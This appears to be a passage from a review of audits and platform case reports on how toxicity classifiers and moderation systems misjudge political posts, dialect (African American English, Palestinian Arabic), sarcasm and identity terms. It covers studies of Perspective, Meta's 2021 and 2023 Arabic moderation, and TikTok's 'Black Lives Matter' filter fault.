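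Finally, a matched test measures how a classifier responds to a sentence, not how often people write similar sentences. In the tweets that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber studied, the "-a" spelling of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of AAE-aligned posts. If all those uses were friendly and a classifier flagged 72% of them, as Perspective did with the reclaimed slurs in *HateCheck*, the word would add about 1.6 percentage points to the share of AAE-aligned posts flagged. That would be a serious harm to the people affected, but the increase is far below 72%.

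As with the Nigerian tweets, the error rate depends on the choice of texts. Hartmann and colleagues measured Perspective's false positive rate at 1.2% on machine-written statements about minorities, 3.3% on long comments and 42.3% on the short posts in HateXplain. A rate for election posts would depend on which slurs, quotations and dialect features people use in them, and how often.

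## Audits on political speech itself

Few audits vary dialect and political content together. Most of the evidence on dialect comes from everyday tweets and artificial sentences, while most audits of political text have no information about the writers' dialect. Tonneau and colleagues came closest by testing a classifier trained on Nigerian tweets about the EndSARS protests and the 2023 election, but they did not compare error rates for Pidgin and standard English. There is even less work of this kind on AAE. Chance and colleagues printed two political posts but chose them for their slurs rather than their dialect.

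To find out whether political content makes dialect errors worse, an auditor would need harmless posts of four kinds (political and everyday, each in AAE and MAE) and the false positive rate for each:

extra effect = (AAE political − MAE political) − (AAE everyday − MAE everyday)

Suppose the rates are 12% for dialect and 5% for standard language in political posts, and 8% and 4% in everyday ones. The dialect gap is then 7 percentage points in political posts and 4 in everyday ones, so political content adds 3 points to the gap. Existing audits of political speech compare styles, subjects or targets instead, and each covers one part of the problem.

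### Joking insults and polite hate

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score the toxicity of about 114,000 tweets and compared the averages for different accounts. The averages ranged from 16.68% to 37.81% for prominent US drag queens and from 21.30% to 28.87% for white nationalists. Some drag queens scored well above every white nationalist in the sample, though others scored below all of them.

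The researchers' explanation draws on mock impoliteness, a linguistics term for remarks that look like insults but that the people involved understand as friendly. Earlier work in queer linguistics had described it as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility. *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* uses backstage conversations and interviews to examine one form, the cutting remarks that drag queens make about each other. Outsiders could easily take these remarks as real insults, but other drag queens valued them because they saw a need for "building a thick skin" against hostility from inside and outside the LGBT community.

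Dias Oliva and colleagues read tweets as well as scoring them, and concluded that Perspective did not account for social context. It gave high toxicity scores to conventionally offensive words that had a different meaning in these tweets. However, a tweet is more public than a backstage conversation, and a stranger who sees it may be offended.

The comparison with white nationalists is harder to interpret, because Perspective may score joking insults too high or politely worded hate too low, and either error could produce the result. For example, a drag queen's account might average 0.35 and a white nationalist's 0.25. If the correct scores were 0.15 and 0.25, Perspective overrated the drag queen's toxicity. If they were 0.35 and 0.60, it underrated the white nationalist's. The published averages would be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, because training a classifier on drag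 humour would not help it recognise politely worded racism.

There is good reason to expect the second error. ADL (2022), a US organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, compared white supremacist speech online with ordinary speech. The markers it identified in white supremacist speech include complaints about white decline, conspiracy theories about Jews, and descriptions of Jews as a race rather than a religious group. A writer can express all of these without a slur or swearword. ADL argues that these themes are consistent enough for platforms to recognise. But a classifier that learned to flag them by subject could also flag people who write about white supremacy to oppose it, a mistake commercial services already make.

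It is debatable whether a low toxicity score for polite hate is an error. A calm paragraph about the decline of the white race isn't rude, so a classifier of rudeness might be right to score it low. But Perspective also defines toxicity by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, and such a paragraph could well make some readers leave. That criterion can miss harm, because people who meet the same abuse every week may be hurt by it and stay anyway.

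An account's average score is also a poor indication of how many of its tweets a platform would remove. With a removal threshold of 0.7, an account that averages 0.38 would lose no tweets if they all scored 0.38, but it would lose 35% of them if that share scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.1. The comparison is convincing evidence that Perspective's scores are a poor guide to which accounts are hateful, but it doesn't provide a false positive rate for drag queens. It also can't separate the effect of style on the scores from the effect of subject, because the researchers compared whole accounts rather than tweets on the same topic.

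### Sarcasm and incivility on television news

Some political scientists have used toxicity scores to measure how civil a programme or a parliament is on average. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested this approach on transcripts of three US programmes from February 2019: *PBS NewsHour*, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on the left-leaning channel MSNBC, and *Hannity* on the right-leaning Fox News. They kept only the 17 days for which they had transcripts of all three, 51 in total.

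For the human ratings, one research assistant read each transcript and marked speaking turns that seemed notably civil or uncivil. The team then extracted 219 passages of about 200 words each, some around the marked turns and some at random. Two other assistants, who didn't know why each passage had been chosen, rated it from 1 to 10 on four scales: polite to rude, friendly to hostile, cooperative to quarrelsome, and calm to agitated. A passage's incivility score was the average of all its ratings, with 10 as the worst. Pairs of raters agreed well, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.86.

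People rated Fox as the least civil, followed by MSNBC and then PBS. On the ten-point scale, the gap was about two points between Fox and MSNBC and one point between MSNBC and PBS. Perspective also scored Fox as the most toxic, but it scored PBS as significantly more toxic than MSNBC. Its scores for the passages had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings. For whole transcripts, the correlation between the number of turns that people marked as uncivil and the number that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above was only 0.29.

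Much of Perspective's error on MSNBC came from sarcasm. In one passage, a speaker wondered whether anything in Donald Trump's presidency was "really done and dusted" before *Fox & Friends* said so. Human raters gave the passage 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, but Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.12. The incivility on Fox involved more name-calling, which is closer to the online comments in Perspective's training data. A researcher who relied on the scores would therefore have underestimated MSNBC's incivility relative to Fox's.

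Perspective also made the opposite error, flagging more turns as uncivil than the human reader did. The reader marked an average of 0.29 turns per PBS programme as uncivil, while Perspective scored more than one per programme at 0.5 or above. On Fox, it flagged about six turns per programme, compared with the reader's 4.5. Yet among the longer passages that people had rated as civil or borderline, only one scored above 0.5, so a moderator looking for the worst passages would have had few false alarms. The scores were much less useful for comparing averages, because they barely changed with the human rating until it reached about six.

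The passages aren't a representative sample of the programmes. The team built 70% of the Fox passages around a turn marked as uncivil, compared with 30% for MSNBC and 19% for PBS, so the two-point gap between Fox and MSNBC in the human ratings is probably larger than it would be for randomly chosen minutes. The sampling doesn't explain why Perspective ranked PBS and MSNBC in the opposite order from the human raters, since both rated the same passages. The human raters were all undergraduates at one university, though, and may not have heard partisan sarcasm as the programmes' viewers would.

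A system that classified more than 12 million tweets directed at women candidates during campaigns in Canada, the United States and New Zealand had the same weakness. It missed insults to particular well-known women that a human reader would have found obvious. According to conference notes on the research blog snurb.info, a speaker who had compared ready-made incivility tools with human coding warned that such tools tend to emphasise "bad language" over more complex forms of toxicity.

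These results suggest that classifiers tend to score blunt, casual wording too high and can miss insults phrased formally or ironically. Two people who dislike a president equally can get very different scores if one swears and the other is sarcastic. None of this evidence involves dialect, and Hede and colleagues state that their work doesn't cover AAE.

### Subjects that raise scores

Hede and colleagues also looked for individual words that raised Perspective's scores. Earlier audits had usually started with a list of about 50 suspected words. Hede's team drew a larger sample of words from the news transcripts and compared their scores with those of a reference set. The words that raised scores included "Black", "gay", "Muslim" and "feminist", as well as others common in neutral reporting.

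Jigsaw had already tried to remove such associations and measured its progress with its identity templates. The associations reappeared when Hede and colleagues put the identity terms into different sentences.

Many of the words raised a score without pushing it over a threshold. The researchers call these "sub-errors". They would rarely matter to a moderator, but they can distort an average. If a word adds 0.10 to the score of every turn that contains it, and a third of a programme's turns contain it, the programme's average rises by about 0.03 even if no turn is flagged. American political debate often refers to identity groups, so a programme can look less civil only because it covers civil rights or immigration.

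*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) checked whether newer moderation services have the same problem. The researchers tested Perspective, services from Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic, and a hosted version of Llama Guard on seven datasets, which included short posts by internet users and longer texts about films and television. They tagged texts related to nine groups: women, men, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and people with disabilities.

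For each group they calculated

speech suppression = false positive rate for the group's texts / false positive rate for the whole dataset

A value of 1 means a service wrongly flags texts related to the group at the same rate as texts in general, and a higher value means it does so more often. Because the measure uses false positive rates, a group doesn't score worse simply because more hate speech mentions it.

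The suppression score can make a gap look smaller than it is, because it compares a group's rate with an overall rate that includes the group's own texts. Suppose half the texts relate to a group, and a service wrongly flags 6% of those and 2% of the others. The overall rate is 4%, so the group's suppression score is 1.5, although its texts are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as the rest. Like any ratio, the score also doesn't show the size of the gap in percentage points.

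Seven of the nine groups, all but straight people and Christians, had higher rates of wrongful flagging than the datasets as a whole, with some variation between services. The seven included men and white people, so the higher rates weren't limited to minorities. Texts that didn't concern anyone's identity seem to have been wrongly flagged least often, and any discussion of race or gender carried a higher risk.

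The services also tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about LGBT or straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christians as hateful. The audit wasn't about political posts, but by extrapolation, a polite post about cuts to disability benefits might trigger a different filter from a polite post about planning permission for a mosque. The services made more mistakes on short posts by users, which are closer to what people write about politics online, than on texts typical of generative AI.

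The identity tags describe what a text is about, not who wrote it or in what dialect. This particular error can therefore affect a white speaker of MAE who writes about Black voters, but not a Black speaker of AAE who writes about road repairs.

### Accounts of experienced racism

People who describe racism they have experienced are especially vulnerable to these errors. *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023) compared accounts of racial discrimination with posts about other bad experiences on a neighbourhood social media platform. Both algorithms and human users were more likely to censor the accounts of discrimination. Since both sets of posts were negative, negativity alone can't explain the difference.

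A version of this research published in 2024 tested five widely used moderation algorithms, including large language models that were recent at the time. All five algorithms, as well as the platform's users, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. These results make it harder to dismiss the problem as a flaw of old software, and it could persist if developers train classifiers on users' reports.

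The researchers then ran an experiment on how such removals affect onlookers. Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed viewed the community and their own place in it more negatively. Lee also found that onlookers felt more alienated from the platform. Counting only the people whose posts are removed therefore understates the harm.

Finally, the team reframed the platform's guidelines, which made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence accounts of racism. A conventional toxicity classifier doesn't take the guidelines as input, so reframing them wouldn't change its scores. A language model that moderates from a written policy might respond to new wording, but an experiment on people can't show that it would.

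Some of these posts may break a rule even though they describe real events. Some neighbourhood forums ban all personal accusations, which would include naming a neighbour and calling them a racist. Comparing these posts with other complaints helps, since people also accuse their neighbours of theft or rudeness, but the two sets may still differ in how often they quote abuse or name the person responsible.

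*Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) links this error to the failure to detect polite hate. A microaggression is a small, everyday remark or act that conveys prejudice, often without open hostility. The paper distinguishes committing one ("acts") from describing one that somebody experienced ("recalls"). Toxicity models tend to miss the acts and flag the recalls.

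Two invented posts show why. "You speak so well, I was surprised" is an act that contains only pleasant words. "He was surprised that a Black woman could speak so well, and I'm sick of this racist nonsense" is a recall. It mentions race, names the offence and expresses anger, all of which could raise its score. A single toxicity score can't separate the two kinds of post because it doesn't indicate whether the writer is being racist or objecting to racism. Lowering the threshold to catch posts like the first would flag more posts like the second.

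These posts are political in a broad sense, since discrimination is a matter of law and public debate, but error rates may differ between complaints to neighbours and campaign messages. The finding also doesn't depend on dialect. Posts about discrimination can be flagged for their subject even when they are written in formal MAE, and posts in AAE may also be flagged for their dialect.

### The person a post is aimed at

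Other research examines abuse of politicians. Nakka (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender*, tested Perspective on one million tweets directed at state legislators in all 50 US states in January 2021. The API was better at predicting toxicity towards men than towards women. It also performed better for some racial groups than for others.

This is one of the few audits in which all the text is addressed to politicians, and it covers local ones, who deal with constituents more often than members of Congress do. The race and gender in question are those of the legislators who received the tweets. The writers could have been of any race and used any dialect, so the results aren't evidence about Black or female writers, though they are easy to misread that way.

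Worse performance can also bias a count of Perspective's flags in either direction. Missing insults to women makes their treatment look better than it is, while flagging harmless tweets to them makes it look worse. The election monitoring system described above missed insults to women, but it was a different system applied to different elections, so its errors don't show which kind Perspective makes with tweets to state legislators.

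Dialect could still affect the results by race, because Black legislators may hear from more constituents who write in AAE. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of AAE, some of its errors on tweets to Black legislators would come from the writers' dialect. An auditor could check this by estimating the dialect of each tweet and comparing error rates by legislators' race within each dialect. Without that step, an audit can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the writer's dialect.

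The sample is from January 2021. Supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January, and many tweets to politicians that month were probably angrier than usual. This makes the sample useful for testing Perspective on angry tweets, but its error rates might not apply to a quieter month.

### What disappears when toxic tweets are removed

All of these audits test whether a score is right. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) studied how political debate as a whole would change if a platform acted on the scores. They removed tweets above various toxicity thresholds from a sample of 5 million political tweets and measured how much the remaining content had changed.

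Habibi and colleagues used an unusually good sample. An earlier team had selected accounts by random account number and kept those of users in the United States. Habibi and colleagues collected about 400 million tweets from the 432,882 accounts still active at the start of 2022. They removed retweets and tweets in other languages, trained a classifier to identify political tweets, and drew the 5 million at random from the tweets it identified. Unlike a search for hashtags or slurs, this method doesn't favour tweets that are already heated.

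The sample is missing newer accounts because its account numbers only went up to 2³², and Twitter later introduced longer ones. About 13% of the original accounts were no longer active, and these may include some that Twitter had suspended for abuse. The researchers used Perspective's language labels to remove non-English tweets. Blodgett and colleagues found that other language filters wrongly rejected AAE more often than White-aligned English. If Perspective's did the same, the sample contains too little AAE.

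To measure change, the researchers used a language model to turn each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, known as an embedding, much as CLIP does. They then compared the full set of tweets with the set left after removal, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

distance = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings before and after removal, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how widely the tweets spread around those averages, and Σ is the mean of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The first term measures how far the average embedding has moved and the second measures how much the spread has changed, so both are zero if nothing has changed.

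In an invented example, each tweet has one number for how much it is about policing, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. After removal, the average is −0.2 and the variance is 0.9. The first term is 0.04 / (8 × 0.95), or about 0.0053, and the second is about 0.0007, for a total of 0.006. Most of the total comes from the shift away from policing, and the rest from the smaller spread of the remaining tweets.

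Removing toxic tweets produced this distortion, which grew as the threshold fell, but removing tweets at random did not. At a threshold of 0.8, the distortion was about as large as that from deleting four randomly chosen topics out of the 67 in the data. The pattern held when Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation service replaced Perspective, and Habibi and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in a later version of the paper.

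The researchers tested whether the distortion came only from the loss of rude words by altering the embeddings so that they no longer reflected a tweet's toxicity score. The results hardly changed, so the distortion came mainly from subjects that people discuss in toxic language more often than others. A platform that removes the most toxic tweets therefore also removes part of the discussion of those subjects.

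Habibi and colleagues point out that this distortion would occur even with a perfect measure of hate speech, as long as people are more hateful about some subjects than others. The distortion is therefore not evidence that the classifiers made mistakes, though classifier bias could add to it. If Perspective overrates the toxicity of tweets that mention Black or Muslim people, as it did with the news transcripts, filtering by its scores will remove too many tweets about racism or immigration. The study can't separate the effect of such errors from that of real differences in rudeness. It also assumes that users don't change their behaviour, though they might tone down their posts or leave.

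The proposed alternative is to have a language model rewrite toxic tweets instead of deleting them. In the study's tests, this reduced toxicity and distorted the content less. It might not be much of an improvement for people who write in AAE. The model could replace harmless dialect along with the swearing, and writers may not want their opinions published in somebody else's English.

### Dialect, register and topic

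The table sorts these findings by what differed between the texts.

| Study | Texts | Main finding | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dias Oliva and colleagues | Tweets by drag queens and white nationalists | Some drag queens averaged higher toxicity | Register and reclaimed language |
| Hede and colleagues | Television news | Perspective missed sarcasm | Register |
| Hede and colleagues | Television news | Identity words raised scores | Topic |
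| Proebsting and colleagues | User posts, film and television texts | Services wrongly flagged more texts about most identity groups | Topic |
| Lee | Neighbourhood posts | Algorithms and users flagged accounts of racism | Topic |
| Habibi and colleagues | Political tweets | Removing toxic tweets shifted the mix of subjects | Topic |
| Nakka | Tweets to state legislators | Performance differed by the target's gender and race | Target |

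None of these findings is about dialect. The claim that classifiers penalise dialect in political posts is still inferred from studies of everyday tweets and matched sentences. This inference relies on the reasonable assumption that a classifier that misclassifies AAE in a joke will also misclassify it in a complaint about taxes.

Adding up the separate findings won't give the error rate for political posts in AAE either. If the harmless dialect word again adds 1.35 to the log-odds and a mention of Muslims adds 1.5, either feature alone leaves a harmless post below a threshold of 0.5, so separate audits of topic and dialect would find no false alarms. Together, the two features raise the post's probability from 10% to 66%, and the classifier flags it.

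## Case reports from platforms

Users, journalists and the companies themselves sometimes disclose how platforms moderated political posts in dialect. These case reports describe working systems and real users. An outside test of a commercial classifier covers only one part of such a system, while a case report can also cover the threshold in use at the time, the human reviewers, the penalties and the appeals.

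Case reports are much less useful for measuring bias. Outsiders rarely see a post's score, so they often can't tell whether a classifier, a word list or a person made the mistake. They hear about posts that a platform removed but not about similar posts that it left up, and they need both to calculate an error rate. Case reports also lack a control, such as the same complaint in another dialect. Human Rights Watch (2023), for example, reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship of content about Palestine, from over 60 countries, and warned that they were not necessarily representative. The error rate would be over 10% if those mistakes came from 10,000 decisions, but about 0.001% if they came from 100 million.

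### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Meta's moderation of Arabic is the best-documented case, because the company let outsiders examine some of its internal data. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, and civil society groups complained to Meta about restrictions on Palestinian speech. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, then called for an outside review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to conduct it.

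BSR (2022) interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, and reviewed individual cases and data on human and automated enforcement. It concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected possible violations in Arabic, before anyone reported them, at a much higher rate than in Hebrew. BSR attributed much of that difference to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations and to its software, which included a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

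Arabic speakers share a formal written standard, but on social media many write in their own dialect. BSR judged that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because Palestinian Arabic is less common. BSR's other reason was that Meta had trained the classifiers on the decisions of human reviewers, some of whom lacked the language skills and cultural knowledge to judge these posts, so the classifiers had probably learned their mistakes. Hebrew posts were easier to review because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in one country.

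The second reason is the mechanism that Sap and colleagues had described for AAE, here operating in a commercial system and on political posts. However, BSR inferred it from how the system was built and did not measure error rates by dialect. Elsewhere, BSR wrote only that the classifiers "may have higher error rates for Palestinian Arabic" and listed this among possible causes for Meta to investigate. Another possible cause was that Meta had sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. The two problems could reinforce each other, because if a classifier flags a harmless post and a reviewer who can't read it properly confirms the flag, that decision can become another wrong label in the training data.

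Meta also left up real violations, including praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis. Its staff and documents indicated that it had missed more violations in Hebrew than in Arabic. BSR attributed this largely to the lack of a Hebrew classifier and the loss of Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis. Some Israeli users also lost posts or faced account restrictions by mistake. Without a Hebrew classifier, Meta wrongly removed fewer posts by Hebrew speakers but gave the targets of abuse in Hebrew less protection.

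Dialect is only one possible explanation for the difference in wrongful removals. The number each user suffers is the product of three things:

wrongful removals per user = harmless posts per user × share of them that Meta checks × false positive rate

If Meta's software checks three times as large a share of posts in Arabic as in Hebrew, Arabic speakers will have three times as many posts wrongly removed, even if the false positive rate is the same. Poor handling of a dialect raises only the false positive rate. BSR had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules, and it said its review should not be considered an audit.

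Some of the harm came from rules and human error. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations banned praise of Hamas, with no exception for its role as the government of Gaza. Someone in Gaza who praised a local official's work could break that rule in formal Arabic, and a classifier that flagged the post would be applying the policy correctly. Separately, a contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and #AlAqsa ended up on a block list. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although many people were using it for posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

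### Meta's response

Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and to study the feasibility of six. It rejected one, on funding legal research, and added that publishing its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. The table traces five recommendations that affect classifier errors or users' ability to challenge them.

| Recommendation | September 2022 | September 2023 | December 2025 |
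|---|---|---|---|
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Studying feasibility | In progress | Complete |
| Consider a classifier for specific Arabic dialects | Implementing | Complete | Complete |
| Continue work on Hebrew classifiers | Implementing | Complete | Complete |
| Tell users exactly how a post broke a rule | Implementing in part | In progress | No further action |
| Track hateful attacks by the group targeted | Studying feasibility | In progress | No further action |

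Meta (2023) marked the second recommendation "complete" based only on an analysis and a plan to add dialect identification to its systems. A dialect-specific classifier could be one that detects hostile speech in Palestinian Arabic, which would directly address BSR's concern, but Meta experimented with one that identifies a post's dialect. Knowing the dialect helps the company choose a reviewer, but it doesn't make the hostile-speech classifier more accurate.

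The routing system took longer. Meta (2024) described it as still in progress in September 2024, and Meta (2025) reported that it had launched that November. The system detects a post's dialect and prioritizes sending the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but its 2025 update included no error rates from before or after the launch. Better routing could also improve the classifiers if Meta retrains them on these moderators' decisions.

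Meta's Hebrew classifier shows why a company's own progress reports need checking. Meta had launched it by September 2022 and marked the work complete a year later. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) that cites the Wall Street Journal, Meta admitted internally in October 2023 that it was not using the classifier on Instagram because it did not work well enough. Meta had warned in its original response that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain for less widely spoken languages because training takes a lot of text. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reported that Meta had a system for evaluating the accuracy of its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew. If so, Meta would have had difficulty comparing its accuracy in the two languages.

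Meta also changed its rules and penalties. In January 2024 it replaced its ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations with a narrower ban on "glorification", and it later allowed more discussion of them in contexts such as elections and peace agreements. *Israel and Palestine*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues that two years after the review Meta was still removing too much content about Palestine while leaving inflammatory Hebrew posts online.

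In February 2023, Meta began limiting Facebook users' activity from the seventh standard strike instead of the second, a change that may have mattered more to people who write in a dialect that software misclassifies. BSR had found that wrongful removals left users with "strikes", which reduced their posts' visibility and stayed on record unless they appealed. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1% of one person's harmless posts and 2% of another's, because it handles the second person's dialect less well. If each removal brings one strike and the errors are independent, the chance of at least two strikes after 100 harmless posts is 26% for the first person and 60% for the second. The chance of at least seven strikes is about 0.007% for the first and 0.4% for the second. Raising the threshold therefore makes wrongful limits rare for both, but increases the second person's risk from about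 twice the first's to nearly 60 times.

### Lower thresholds in October 2023

Hateful comments surged on Instagram after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Meta tightened its automatic filters. Meta normally hid a comment if its software was at least 80% certain that it broke the rules. It cut this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell reported these changes in the Wall Street Journal story *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the figures in a letter to Meta that December.

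Schechner and colleagues also reported that Meta's tools had performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic. Meta was therefore using its lowest threshold where people were most likely to write in that dialect.

A lower threshold multiplies the errors a classifier already makes. The table shows how many harmless comments out of 100,000 are hidden in an invented example. The log-odds of harmless comments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. The average is −4 in a dialect the classifier handles well and −3 in one it handles poorly. This shift of 1 is smaller than the weight of the single dialect word in the earlier example (1.35).

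| Threshold | Dialect handled well | Dialect misread | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 173 | 157 |
| 40% | 828 | 4,184 | 3,356 |
| 25% | 2,654 | 10,247 | 7,593 |

At a threshold of 80%, the classifier is biased but hides few harmless comments in either dialect. Lowering the threshold to 25% hides about 60 times as many harmless comments in the misread dialect, affecting 7,593 more people. The ratio of hidden harmless comments between the dialects still falls from 11 to 4, because the lower threshold also hides many more harmless comments in the other dialect. With a threshold of 25% for one dialect's region and 40% for the other's, the ratio rises to 12.

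A Meta spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. This makes some statistical sense. If the odds that a comment breaks the rules rise fivefold and comments otherwise look the same as before, a comment with a score of 25% has a 62.5% chance of breaking them. But if the classifier also adds 1 to the log-odds of every comment in that dialect, the chance is only 38%, and most comments at the cut-off do not break the rules. Meta would need error rates by dialect to know which case applied.

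The Oversight Board confirmed in December 2023 that Meta had also lowered its thresholds for automatic removal under several policies, including its hate speech policy, and that this made wrongful removals more likely. According to the Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, Meta said the changes applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, and it had not reversed them by 11 December. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office noted that Meta admitted lowering its thresholds but did not acknowledge setting a lower threshold specifically for the Palestinian territories.

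None of these thresholds depended on dialect. A regional threshold for the Palestinian territories also affects people there who write in English, and it would cause extra false alarms even if the classifier handled every dialect equally well. Some of the errors did not involve dialect, such as when Instagram reportedly hid comments because they contained the Palestinian flag emoji.

Appeals did not always correct the mistakes. The Oversight Board reviewed the removal of a video that appeared to show the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software had removed the post and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score and without human review. If a classifier mislabels a post because of its dialect, an appeal decided by a classifier with the same fault won't correct the error.

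The published totals don't show how many mistakes there were. According to The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024), Meta told Warren that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after 7 October, but it gave no breakdown by language. Even with a breakdown, an auditor would need to know how many posts people wrote in each language and how many of the removed posts were harmless.

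### "Black Lives Matter" on TikTok

In July 2021, the TikTok creator Ziggi Tyler found that he couldn't put "Black Lives Matter" in his profile on the platform's Creator Marketplace, an invitation-only service that connects creators with sponsors. Smith (2021) reported in *TikTok's algorithm misreads creator's pro-Black profile as a threat* that the service also rejected "Black success" and "I am a Black man" as inappropriate, but accepted "supporting white supremacy".

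Tyler had in effect run a matched test by hand. The service accepted "white voices" but not "Black voices". TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* reports that the service also accepted "Asian lives matter" and "Arab lives matter". These comparisons are good evidence that the word "Black" triggered the rejections. Dialect does not explain them, because all the phrases are in standard English.

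TikTok apologised and said it had fixed the fault. It explained that its filter flagged phrases typical of hate speech regardless of word order. The filter had associated "Black" with "audience", which contains the letters "die". A rule meant to catch a death threat against Black people could therefore match a harmless profile that mentioned a Black creator and an audience. "I am a Black man" doesn't contain "die", so the explanation works only if "audience" or another word containing those letters appeared elsewhere in the profile.

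This fault is cruder than a trained classifier's bias, and a developer can fix it by matching whole words in order, without collecting new labels. It affected anyone who wrote about being Black, whatever their dialect. TikTok pointed out that its main platform allowed the slogan. The case is clear evidence of a broken filter on political and racial vocabulary, but it should not be counted as evidence on AAE.

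### Facebook's internal research on race

In 2019, Facebook researchers studied an automated system for removing Instagram accounts and found that it was about 50% more likely to disable the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black than those of users who seemed to be white. Current and former employees told NBC News about the study in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*. They also said that managers had told them to stop the research and not to share the findings with colleagues.

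Accounts of what Instagram did next differ. The Hill reported that the company introduced the system despite the finding. According to The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users Much More*, the researchers had tested proposed rules, and Instagram adopted a modified version that it did not let them test. The 50% figure may therefore not describe any system that users encountered. The company called the method flawed. Alex Schultz, a Facebook vice president, denied that the company had ignored research and said it had set additional standards for studying bias.

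The figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean that the system disabled 3 accounts in 1,000 instead of 2, or 30% instead of 20%. The researchers inferred race from activity, and the reports don't establish how many of the disabled accounts had broken the rules. The system was part of how Instagram handled reports of bullying and harassment, so other users may have reported Black users' posts more often. The system may also have misclassified AAE. The finding is a strong reason to test for dialect bias, but it doesn't establish that dialect bias was the cause.

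Drawing on a second set of internal documents, Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg reported in the Washington Post in 2021 that Facebook had stopped its algorithms from automatically deleting many slurs, because they couldn't easily distinguish abuse from friendly use within a community. The change meant that fewer posts with reclaimed slurs were wrongly deleted, but more abuse stayed online. Facebook's researchers had found that the software often failed to remove the most derogatory racist posts, while about 90% of the hate speech it did remove was contemptuous statements about white people and men.

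Black users had complained for years that the same software mistook their posts about racism for hate speech. The civil rights campaigner Rashad Robinson told Dwoskin and colleagues that Facebook dismissed such complaints as isolated incidents and asked for data. Campaigners could hardly have supplied it because Facebook held the scores and error rates.

### Less automatic enforcement since January 2025

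In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated searches would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that it would rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. A few months later, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook acted on 3.4 million items under its hate policy that quarter, the fewest since 2018.

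A platform can make fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts, even if its software is no more accurate. If it removes 1 million posts and 10% of the removals are wrong, it makes 100,000 mistakes. If it removes 500,000 at the same error rate, it makes 50,000. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, made this argument about Meta's figures, and it also applies to dialect. If a classifier wrongly flags harmless AAE posts three times as often as harmless MAE posts, running it less often protects many AAE speakers from wrongful flags but leaves the ratio at three to one.

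The benefit probably varies by group. An AAE speaker's joke that looks like an insult is now less likely to be removed automatically, because Meta searches less for minor violations. Palestinians have less reason to expect improvement, because BSR found that many of the wrongful removals in 2021 fell under the policies on dangerous organisations and incitement to violence, and Meta still searches automatically for terrorist content.

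Relying on users' reports also makes moderation depend on users' judgement of what is hostile. Lee found that users of a neighbourhood platform disproportionately flagged accounts of racism, so users may now be making some of the errors that classifiers made before. Less enforcement can also leave more harmful content online. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta acknowledged that changes meant to reduce mistakes had made violent and graphic content more common on Facebook, and said it had taken steps to correct this.

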